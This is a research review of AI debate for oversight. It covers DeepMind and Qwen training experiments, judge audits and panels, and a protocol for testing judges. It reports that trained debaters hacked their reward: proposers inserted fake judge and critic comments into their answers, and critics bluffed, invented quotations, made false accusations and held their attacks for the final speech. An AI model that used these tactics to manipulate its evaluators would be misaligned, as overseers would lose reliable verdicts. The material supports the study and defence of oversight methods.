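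The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. But after about 50 steps of the long version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct proposals. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen judged the debates itself.

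In the transcripts, the critic won by condemning every proposal as inadequate, in strong emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. In the long version, it also learned to agree with the proposal at first and then declare it wrong in the final speech, which the proposer couldn't answer. The experimenters blamed the rules for both tactics, since a critic that always gains from a rejection and always has the last word has little reason to be honest.

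The proposer was able to keep improving while the judge got worse because correct proposals earn more reward as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Training would stop favouring correct answers only if the judge accepted both equally often, for example by rejecting everything.

The accuracy gains are tentative because they come from one run per condition and because the experimenters spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the run without a critic. The evidence that the critic attacked the judge is stronger, since the same behaviour appeared with both judges.

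### Training without a critic

The most thorough study so far is by Kenton and colleagues, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only for scoring, except in one comparison run that rewarded the proposer directly for being right.

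In the runs without a critic, the judge read each solution eight times, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The reward rose throughout training. Accuracy rose at first and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily, which means the proposer was increasingly winning votes for wrong answers.

The proposer did this partly by impersonating other participants, inserting commentary into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such text after 30% of training, and almost all did after 60%. The proposer also adopted a more authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was not updated during training, so this change must have come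 from the text it was given.

One published transcript concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are left. It assumed that letter 9 was always typed first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every choice of remaining letters gives 704.

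The solution then added remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who approved the reasoning. The real judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted 128 as the answer. A real critic could have pointed out the missing cases in one sentence.

Attacks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The reward from the judge carried over to new problems more easily. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge is often the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a proposer that learns to fool the judge on a few problems might also be able to fool it on many others.

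Zhou found a more extreme version of the same failure. During training on school mathematics with little room for reasoning, a Qwen3 model's pass rate with the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the errors, so changing the judge would not have solved the problem. Even a strict panel drawn from three families accepted 55% of the errors.

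### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The two roles split the reward in proportion to the judge's votes. Both could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. Each run limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward for exceeding the limit.

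To decide which speech deserved the credit, the researchers picked one turn at random, sampled several versions of it and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. They updated the model only on the speeches from that turn. About half of the training examples therefore trained the model to propose, and the rest to criticise.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy peaked slightly higher and then levelled off instead of declining. Late in training, the proposer did not impersonate the judge, though it still used shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

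| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers shows roughly what the model could achieve with a perfect reward. Using the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

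This percentage is imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. It would have been 24% if debate's advantage had been one point smaller, and 67% if it had been one point larger. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent. They also combined four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, compared them with three runs without a critic, and had only one run on correct answers.

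The fact that accuracy held up matters more than the two extra points. In real use, a developer would have no correct answers to show where the peak is, so they might train well past it. The extra training would make the model worse without a critic, but with one it would mostly waste computing time, at least over the length of training the researchers tried.

Some debates worked as intended. In one transcript, the proposer minimised an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic explained, in fewer than 100 words, that at this bound the relevant equation had only one real solution when it needed three positive ones. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution to a problem about a geometric sequence, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

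As training went on, however, the critic stopped conceding when solutions were correct. It learned to point out skipped steps, which convinced the judge, and to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether numbers had to be real. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes, but they occasionally won a few, which earned the critic some reward.

Training the critic alongside the proposer seems to have been necessary. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, results were similar to or worse than those without a critic. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests, however, an ordinary critic helped, and selecting its strongest critiques added no measurable benefit. The most likely reason for the difference is that a proposer under long training learns to get past a critic that never changes, whereas selection from a fixed pool gives it much less chance to adapt. But the unchanging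 critics in the training study were also separate models, which could have affected the results too.

### What happened without word limits

Debate's success depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer speeches and soon won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured verbose critiques. In a post about the results, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

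The limit applied only to the text the critic showed the judge. The critic could still reason privately at any length, so it had the same opportunity to find an error but less room to overwhelm the judge with text. The limit did not make the critic honest, however. With a 150-word limit, it used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers describe critics demanding, in capital letters, that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw.

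Two methods meant to make the judge less likely to reward a single proposer by mistake did not work. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because formatting took effort away from the mathematics. Debates that allowed a draw were no better than training without a critic.

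Kenton and colleagues see the word limit as a compromise because it can also cut honest argument. No one has yet measured how many good objections the limit excluded. Accuracy and peak performance were similar at limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which suggests the limit did little harm on these problems, but competition mathematics suits short objections unusually well. An objection to a long research report or a large program could need far more space.

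### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

Debate is less useful to a judge that can solve the problem itself. To test a judge that can't, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

The weakened judge was easier to exploit in every case. Judge MCC held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critic and worst with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because its performance was already stable.

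The critic made up quotations from the proposer and falsely accused it of misreading the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it learned to use capital letters and make accusations too. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates. In one of them, the critic told the judge to scrutinise a calculation without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

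The rebuttal let the proposer correct false accusations, but it also meant the critic no longer spoke last. The study had no neutral-text control to separate these two effects.

### Prompts for honesty and for deception

Most of the debate runs began with a prompt that told the critic to be honest, confirm correct solutions, criticise only errors that changed the answer and put the truth ahead of winning. In another version, the prompt told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics that had started with either prompt attacked correct solutions and quibbled over details.

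The critic's reward explains why. Suppose a solution is correct. If the critic says so, all eight votes go to the proposer and the critic's reward is zero. If the critic quibbles and wins one vote, its reward is 0.125, so training makes quibbling more likely. A prompt affects how the critic behaves at the start, but each update moves it toward whatever wins more votes.

Reward can override a harmful prompt too. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give convincing solutions with wrong final answers. These proposers started with much lower accuracy, and one of them wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. After training, they solved the problems correctly instead, apparently because this was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. Their peak accuracy was similar to that of proposers with the ordinary prompt.

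The researchers regard this as a mild test because the harmful goal came only from a prompt. A goal acquired in earlier training might be harder to train away. The result was also less encouraging for critics. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training because this often won the debate. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

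An obvious remedy is to use the correct answers to reward the critic. The researchers tried this while keeping the proposer unchanged. The critic learned reasonably well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but it improved very slowly when it had to persuade the judge to reach the right verdict. So the critic could recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge tended not to change its verdict. This remedy also requires correct answers, which a developer won't have for the tasks where debate is most needed.

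### Why the two experiments read differently

The judge got worse in the Qwen experiment, while Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate protects the judge. The two studies' designs differed in several ways.

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Largely within the debaters' ability | Many still too hard for the debaters |
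| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words, before a speech | No fixed limit |
| Critiques | At most 768 tokens each | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer if there was a rebuttal |
| Main measure | Accuracy of proposals | Judge MCC compared with training without a critic |

Critique length is probably the most important difference, because a critic with nearly 600 words per speech has plenty of room for the verbosity that dominated the DeepMind team's early runs.

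Problem difficulty matters because an honest critic needs real errors to point out. If 95% of proposals are correct, an honest critic can win only 5% of debates, and any further reward has to come from misleading the judge. If 70% are correct, it has an honest case in 30% of debates. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why the experimenters restricted its reasoning. The restriction may have made critics more likely to mislead the judge, since a critic with little time to think is less likely to find an error and may find it easier to bluff. It also makes the proposer's gains harder to interpret, because the proposer may have partly learned to solve familiar problems in fewer words.

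Speaking last can't by itself explain the different conclusions, because the critic also spoke last in the DeepMind team's main debate runs, where judge MCC stayed steady. But the critic needs two speeches to agree first and attack later, and only the long version of the Qwen experiment allowed two.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure, so the two sets of results are more compatible than their headlines suggest. In both experiments, proposals improved and the critic attacked the judge. The Qwen experimenters reported how far the judge had declined since the start of training, while Kenton and colleagues asked whether it declined less than it would have without a critic, which is an easier test to pass.

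Two results still conflict. Accuracy collapsed when the DeepMind team let its critic write at length, yet the Qwen proposer kept improving while its critic was misleading the judge. The Qwen runs may have been too short for a collapse, or the weak judge may still have somewhat favored correct proposals. Measuring how often the judge accepted correct and wrong proposals at each stage of both runs would help explain the difference.

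### Does it matter if the critic lies?

The DeepMind team plans to keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over. In their view, the critic exists to put pressure on the proposer, and what it says during training mostly doesn't matter. In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues one side as strongly as possible. They accept that the critic may lie, so long as the proposer learns to give correct and well-behaved answers. The comparison is a little generous to the critic, because courts forbid lawyers from presenting evidence they know to be false.

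The results give this view some support. Proposers improved in both experiments despite manipulative critics, including the critic instructed to mislead. Harsh critiques may even encourage proposers to write clearer solutions, since critics can attack any gap in the reasoning.

But the collapse without word limits shows that a critic's conduct can ruin the proposer's training. A developer with no correct answers to check against might not notice, because the proposer's increasing losses could mean either that the critic was finding more errors or that it was getting better at fooling the judge. Limiting the length of the critic's speeches reduces the danger, but the DeepMind team worries that it could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw, which the proposer would then never learn to avoid.

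Rewarding the critic for lying also seems to risk spreading bad habits into the model's other behaviour, which the accuracy figures cannot reveal. The proposer and the critic were the same model with different prompts, so every update that rewarded the critic for a bluff also changed the model that the developer would go on to use. The DeepMind team uses debate mainly to prevent this kind of spread, and Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment.

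No one knows whether the risk is serious. The model may learn to lie only when its prompt makes it a critic, and the developer could then avoid the lying by not using that prompt. Kenton and colleagues leave tests for deception and flattery outside debate to future work. A useful test would compare the debate-trained model with one trained on correct answers, on ordinary tasks where bluffing might help. Training the critic as a separate model would remove most of the concern, but it would double the memory needed.

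The critic's honesty matters much more if a developer wants to keep running debates after training. The DeepMind team suggests occasionally holding a full debate to catch bad behaviour in a deployed model. A critic that condemns everything would be useless for this, because it would give the same warnings whether the model had behaved well or badly. The argument for letting the critic lie therefore depends on discarding the critic after training, and on evidence, which doesn't yet exist, that its habits don't survive in the proposer.

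### A protocol that failed to train

Better rules might give both sides a reason to be honest, but this helps only if training can teach models to follow those incentives. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a game designed to deal with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to check. In theory, an honest prover can expect to gain, while a dishonest one can expect to lose if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

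In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models to play this game, using questions about long stories. Larger models checked the final claims. The estimator's penalty for each claim was the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability it gave that the claim was true, and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every claim. The prover's reward encouraged it to reach correct answers and to find claims where the estimator's probability was inaccurate.

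Neither player learned much. The smallest model's estimator stayed at about 60% accuracy, and its Brier scores fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Larger versions, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement either. In a sample transcript, the smaller claims were barely related to the larger ones they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5.

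In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the players learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative strategies. Their measurements support a weaker claim, because the prover barely changed and so can't have learned to exploit anything. They also argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and not from scale alone. That may be right, but the models were so small, the debates so short and the checking of claims so unreliable that these limits could explain the failure instead. The experiment does show that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee that real models will find the honest strategy.

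If debaters have not learned to win, a lack of attacks in their speeches is not evidence that the judge would resist attacks. The evaluator should first confirm that training worked by having later versions of each debater play earlier versions of its opponent. When Kenton and colleagues did this, the critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. The win rate between the two current debaters is not enough, because it can stay flat both when they are improving equally fast and when neither is improving.

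## Protecting the judge and testing again

An evaluator who finds that debaters can manipulate the judge can change the judge, the rules of the debate or the debaters' rewards. Word limits and an extra rebuttal have helped in training. Averaging over both speaking orders cancels a position bias, and separating speeches from instructions makes some judges less likely to obey a debater. The protections below are harder to assess, because researchers have tested some only against debaters that weren't trying to mislead the judge and haven't tested others at all.

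| Protection | Attack it addresses | Tested in debate? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks claims itself | False accusations, invented sources, empty confidence | Yes, but with cooperative critics | Longer verdicts; fails on claims beyond the judge's ability |
| Simultaneous final statements | Closing speeches tailored to the opponent's last words | Common in debates, but apparently not tested as a protection in training | Nobody can answer the final claims |
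| Penalties for baseless critiques | Critics that condemn every answer | Only proposed | Discourages honest objections that the judge may not accept |
| Stronger judge | Most attacks, to some extent | Yes, in training | Price; the critic has less to add |
| Specially trained judge | Weaknesses that appear in its training data | Yes, in small experiments | Reliable labels, and retraining as attacks change |
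| Panel of judges | Weaknesses that only one judge has | Yes, but without trained attackers | One more reading per judge |

### When a judge checks what the critic says

A correct objection does no good if the judge ignores it. In the 2024 debates run by Kenton and colleagues, the losing side had often found the flaw in a logic puzzle. But a judge that accepts every objection is no safer, because false accusations then work as well as true ones.

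In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when an AI judge makes good use of a critic. They tested five pairs of models, each with a strong debater and a weaker judge. The proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and the critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancies, the proposer defended its own solution.

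The researchers also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
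| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, while chance could explain the small changes in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy.

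In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the answer alone, and the judge treated the critic's words as claims to verify. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judge summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. These judges did much less checking of their own once a critic appeared. When they read only the critic's opening statement, the rate of checking fell further, to 16% for gpt-oss and 25% for the smaller Qwen pair.

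Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two whose debates didn't help, so that gap alone doesn't make debate useful. More text was not enough either, since a second independent consultant did not bring consultancy up to the level of debate on the programming problems. But the study had only five pairs, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it can't show which condition matters more or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

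Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. An evaluator who only wants a verdict can probably save money by using one answer and one critique. The result doesn't apply to training, where a rebuttal helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge against a critic that made false accusations.

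### Checking or rubber-stamping?

The high rates of checking are less reassuring than they look, because the reviewers measured them only among correct verdicts. A judge could have the same rates and still defer to the critic whenever the critic is wrong.

A later version of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), gives some evidence of this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly. For the larger Qwen pair, recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, even though this judge had done its own checking in 98% of the reviewed debates. They concluded that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic, although its prompt had told it to verify the solution for itself. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, since critics tend to be wrong on harder questions.

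Copying did little harm in these debates because the critics were cooperative. They could agree with the proposer, and when they were wrong, they had mostly approved wrong answers rather than invented objections to correct ones. A critic trained to win does invent such objections, as the previous section described, and a judge that copied it would reject correct answers. One commenter on the June post called the set-up "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they planned to test both kinds of game under training.

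The same commenter worried that macro-F1 is too high for any judge that accepts and rejects about equally often. The researchers therefore recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. A judge that guesses scores 0 however often it accepts. Debate still led to gains on this measure.

The June version also added competition mathematics. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution without any speeches, so debate looked better than consultancy only because the consultant's extra speeches lowered the judge's score. Evaluators should always include this answer-only comparison.

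### Auditing the critic and the judge beforehand

Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit to check their two conditions before running any debates. The evaluator needs a sample of answers with ground truth from the kind of task where the debate will be used.

The judge first classifies each answer as correct or wrong without help, and the critic does the same. If the critic scores no higher than the judge, debate adds little. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, the judge had a macro-F1 of 0.66 alone and about 0.84 with the critic, within 3 points of the critic's own score. For gpt-oss, the critic scored slightly below the judge, so an evaluator could have predicted that debate would not help.

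The evaluator then reads a sample of verdicts reached with and without a critic, and counts how often the judge tests a claim, for example by running through a counterexample. If the judge tests claims much less often when a critic is present, it may be deferring to the critic. The sample should include both correct and wrong verdicts.

For an adversarial debate, the audit also needs a step in which the evaluator gives the judge false critiques of correct answers. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct answers when a neutral remark follows them and 80% when a true but minor criticism does. This judge might pass the other two steps easily, but if a confident false critique lowers acceptance to 45%, it is not ready for a critic that is rewarded for winning.

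If the judge fails, asking it to verify is unlikely to be enough, since Elasky and colleagues' judges already had that instruction. Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before reading the arguments is a stronger measure, but in Zhou's tests it helped only the judge that could solve a fair number of the problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), an audit of AI solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut, found a similar limit. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. Checking each step separately did not solve this, because a solution can use a shortcut without an error in any step.

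An unchanged judge can also check less as the debaters train. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against the weakened judge, the judge's written responses became shorter under every set of rules they tried, including the one with a rebuttal. An evaluator should therefore repeat the audit on transcripts from late in training.

### Last words and false accusations

In the Qwen training experiment, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first and condemn it in the final speech. Making the last statements simultaneous would prevent a debater from writing a closing speech to exploit the opponent's final words. But the critic could still save its accusation for the end, when the proposer would have no chance to reply.

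The rules could also prevent the ambush by forbidding new claims in the final statements and telling the judge to disregard any that appear. The judge would then have to recognise new claims, which would give a debater another way to try to confuse it. Limiting the critic to one speech is simpler, because the critic then cannot pretend to agree beforehand. Even simultaneous speeches have to be shown to the judge in some order. Elasky and colleagues always showed the judge the critic's speech second, so any preference for the second position would have helped the critic.

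A penalty for baseless critiques addresses the critic's motive, since in Kenton and colleagues' training quibbling paid better than conceding. Suppose instead that an objection earns 1 if the judge upholds it and costs c if the judge dismisses it, while agreeing with the proposer earns 0. If the judge upholds an objection with probability q, the critic's expected reward is:

q − c(1 − q)

The critic gains on average from objecting only when its chance of success, q, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a failed objection. With no penalty, any chance of success is enough. The chance must be above 50% when c = 1 and above 75% when c = 3.

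A quibble that works 20% of the time then earns −0.6 on average when the penalty c is 1, so training should discourage it. But a true objection to a subtle flaw might persuade a weak judge only 40% of the time, which would earn −0.2 and teach the critic to keep quiet about the flaw. The penalty works as intended only if the judge upholds true objections much more often than false ones. To deter a critic whose attack succeeds 90% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 9, and almost no honest critic would then risk objecting.

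Elasky and colleagues plan to test a related reward scheme. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the answer they agreed on is wrong. This lets the critic concede to a correct answer without penalty but discourages it from approving everything. Without ground truth, however, the judge would normally have to decide whether the agreed answer is wrong. The scheme has no training results yet. Kenton and colleagues' debates that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic, which is a reason for caution about rules that make agreement easy.

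### Stronger, stricter and specially trained judges

A more capable judge is usually harder to manipulate, but rarely immune. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the larger MiniMax models. A measure of bias from padding fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. In Kenton and colleagues' training, the weakened judge's MCC with a rebuttal started lower than the normal judge's MCC without one, but declined at about the same rate.

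Upgrading the judge also narrows the critic's advantage, and that advantage made debate useful in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. A developer might then do as well by having the stronger judge read the answer without the debate. Upgrades are also limited, since debate is meant for cases where the debaters are more capable than the judge.

Telling the existing judge to be strict is easy, but it can backfire. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small models that graded answers against a reference solution. When Phi-4-mini reasoned at length, an instruction to be strict reduced its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% because it began to reject correct answers. The larger Phi-4 hardly changed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, GPT-5.2 flagged 46% of a shared set of solutions, compared with about 26% for Gemini and Claude, and it flagged more when the rules were tightened. In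 a debate, a judge that finds fault too readily helps a critic that objects to everything.

Training the judge for the task has had some success, both with Arnesen and colleagues' judge and in the pixel game. Both methods need trustworthy labels, so a developer would have to train the judge on questions with known answers and hope that its resistance carries over to other questions. It may carry over poorly, as it did when the specially trained model in *LongPIBench* was given long documents.

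### Why panels of judges add so little

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote corrects many of them. Laddha and colleagues tested this with 16 small models and 64,824 answers. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time with three times as many model calls. If the panel's members had made mistakes independently, it would have been right about 97% of the time.

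The researchers explain this with a formula for the variance of a panel's error. With K judges, each wrong at a rate ε, and a correlation of ρ between their errors, it is:

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and three judges cut the variance to a third. If ρ is 0.9, three judges cut it only to 93% of the original, and adding more judges can't bring it below 90%.

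Correlations that high do occur. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated 0.94 to 0.97 for panels made of copies of one Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 for MiniMax. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent, at least when every judge had the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 83 items that a cheaper decision model had confidently got wrong. The panel gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Errors in the reference labels might explain part of this agreement, but the panels also did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of the datasets.

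The judges on a panel can also share a weakness to long answers. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a panel that checked whether answers matched their source documents became less reliable as the answers got longer.

Carro and colleagues tested panels that, unlike these, read debates between opponents. The debates used the 100 pairs of statements about little-known technology described earlier. The researchers wanted to know whether debate could correct a judge's existing beliefs, so they first asked each person about a general topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed. They balanced the groups so that about half the people began with the true general belief. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, before and after the debate. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

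AI judges needed a different method because most of them already knew the facts. In some runs, the researchers told the judge in its prompt which general belief to hold. With open models, they also tried to strengthen the belief by adding a demographic persona or altering the model's internal activity. In other runs, they left the judge's beliefs unchanged and asked for its answer before the debate.

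Debate made individual people about 16 points more accurate, while consultancy barely changed their accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that fall. With a false belief planted, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A planted belief is an imperfect substitute for a real one. The prompt told judges both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so some may just have been staying in character.

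Panels of people looked more successful. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of whether pooling human judgments and weighting them by confidence could improve supervision, and Carro and colleagues' results suggest that both help a little. In their data, individuals were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 62.5% for majority votes and 65.3% for confidence-weighted votes. Discussion among the judges added nothing. Most of the improvement came from the debate itself, since majority votes had been right 43.1% of the time before it and confidence-weighted votes 45.8%.

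No AI panel significantly improved on its accuracy before the debate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with weighted votes rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could be chance, and seven copies did not reliably do better than three. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outnumbered judges in these uniform panels gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%).

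Mixed panels, with seven judges drawn from five models, did better. Discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, though this was only 3 points above their accuracy before the debate (61.3%). Outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear whether the different models or the different personas helped.

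### Can a diverse jury limit judge hacking?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for juries on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk because its members would not all make the same errors. They also predict that a jury whose members share a bias will keep that bias, however large the jury is.

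The results fit that prediction well. Panels of one model kept the error their judges shared, and adding judges did not help. There is much less support for the hope that mixed panels do better. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels, but they did not test voting with them, and the studies of AI graders suggest that models from different companies are less diverse than they appear. Confidence-weighted voting worked best with people, but a debater could exploit it by making one judge overconfident, which would increase that judge's influence.

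Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst case, the claims that an adversary could steer the debate toward. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, since their debaters argued fixed statements and received no training. The difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of a debater's speeches fool any given judge and that three judges are fooled independently. Only 2.8% of speeches then fool a majority. A debater that draws 20 speeches has an 88% chance of finding at least one that fools a single judge, and a 43% chance of finding one that fools the panel. With 100 draws, the chance for the panel rises to 94%. Even an ideal jury mostly makes successful attacks take more attempts to find, and if its members share weaknesses, it does little more than increase the cost of judging.

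### Testing the protected judge

Evaluators should treat a protection as effective only after they have optimised the adversary against the protected judge. Attacks found before the protection was added are a poor test, because the debaters had no reason to learn to get past it. Accuracy on ordinary questions is not enough either, for the reason Irving gave in his post for UK AISI.

The unprotected judge should also be tested against adversaries that have had the same amount of extra training. Suppose existing attacks lower a judge's accuracy to 60%, and a panel raises it to 76%, a gain of 16 points. After more training against the panel, accuracy falls to 65%. The same amount of extra training against the original judge might have lowered its accuracy to 57%. The panel would then be worth 8 points, rather than the 5 points found by comparing 65% with the old 60%. If the panel triples the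 cost of judging, the evaluator can compare it with other uses of the money, such as a single stronger judge.

A reasonable order of work is:

1. Measure the unprotected judge on the answers alone, on debates without attacks and on debates with them. Record both error rates as well as accuracy.
2. Audit the critic and the judge, including the judge's response to false critiques of correct answers.
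3. Add one protection and repeat the debates without attacks. If the judge now rejects many more correct answers, the protection may cost more than it saves.
4. Rerun the scripted attacks on both sides. Drop the protection if it fails here, since this test is cheap and the later ones are not.
5. Run best-of-N selection using the protected judge's own verdicts. With a panel, select on the vote of the whole panel. Include debaters prompted to attack the protection itself, for example by faking a calculation for a judge that likes to see one.
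6. If the verdicts will serve as a training reward, train debaters against the protected and unprotected judges for equally long, and compare judge MCC and both error rates throughout. Confirm that the debaters really did get better at winning.
7. Test the final combination of protections on questions that played no part in the earlier steps. Protections can interfere with one another, as when a word limit leaves the critic no room to explain a claim that the judge is supposed to check.

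If the judge model, its prompt or the debate rules later change, the evaluator returns to step 3 and adds the attacks that worked last time to the scripted set.
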